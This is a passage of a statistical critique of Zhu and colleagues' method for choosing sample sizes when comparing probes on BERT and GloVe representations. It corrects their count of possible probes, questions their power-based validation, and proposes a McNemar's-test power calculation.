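of the best possible probe's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸ and choose n so that this bound equals half the difference between R₁ and R₂. If both probes are that close to their best possible accuracy, more data should not reverse their order.

The calculation depends on F. A probe on d dimensions has d + 1 weights, counting the intercept, and a computer typically stores each in 32 bits, which allows 2³² values. Because the weights can vary independently, there are (2³²)^(d + 1) possible probes, not 2³² × (d + 1) as Zhu and colleagues count. For example, two weights with ten possible values each give 100 combinations, not 20.

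The correction makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. For d = 4,096 and 65,536 training examples, Zhu and colleagues get a bound of 0.039. The correct count gives 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require about 73 million examples instead of the 40,000 they give.

A probe may need far fewer than 73 million examples, because the bound covers the worst case over every possible setting of the weights and ignores the penalty. Real learning curves often level off after a few hundred examples.

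With the original count, the number of dimensions hardly affects the recommended training size. For d = 768, it is about 384 divided by the squared difference in accuracy, and for d = 4,096 it is only 3.5% larger. The recommendation is therefore a rule of thumb based almost entirely on the accuracy difference measured in the pilot, and that difference is noisy. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with GloVe on recognising verb tense, pilots of different sizes gave recommendations from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples.

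Their estimates of power don't depend on the bound. They drew test sets repeatedly from a large dataset, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often the result was significant. The training sets were always four times as large as the test sets, so a larger test set also meant better-trained probes.

| Comparison | Difference in pilots | Test examples for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a BERT damaged by training on scrambled text, on spotting swapped words | 0.09 to 0.15 | 256 |
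| BERT and GloVe, on verb tense | 0.01 to 0.05 | between 1,024 and 4,096 |
| Logistic probe and small neural network on BERT, on spotting swapped words | 0.01 to 0.02 | more than 16,384 |

Zhu and colleagues say that these results support their formula, because the sample sizes it recommended always gave enough power. But in the first comparison, 1,024 training examples were enough, while the formula recommended between 17,000 and 50,000. Recommendations that far above the requirement would pass this check whether or not the formula was derived correctly.

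A better use of a pilot is to measure how often exactly one of the two probes is right. That rate and the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter can then be used to calculate the test set size that gives McNemar's test the desired power. For the third comparison, Zhu and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that there is no difference between the logistic probe and the neural network. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the sentences, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with a power of 0.8 takes about 15,700 test examples, and their largest test set had 16,384.
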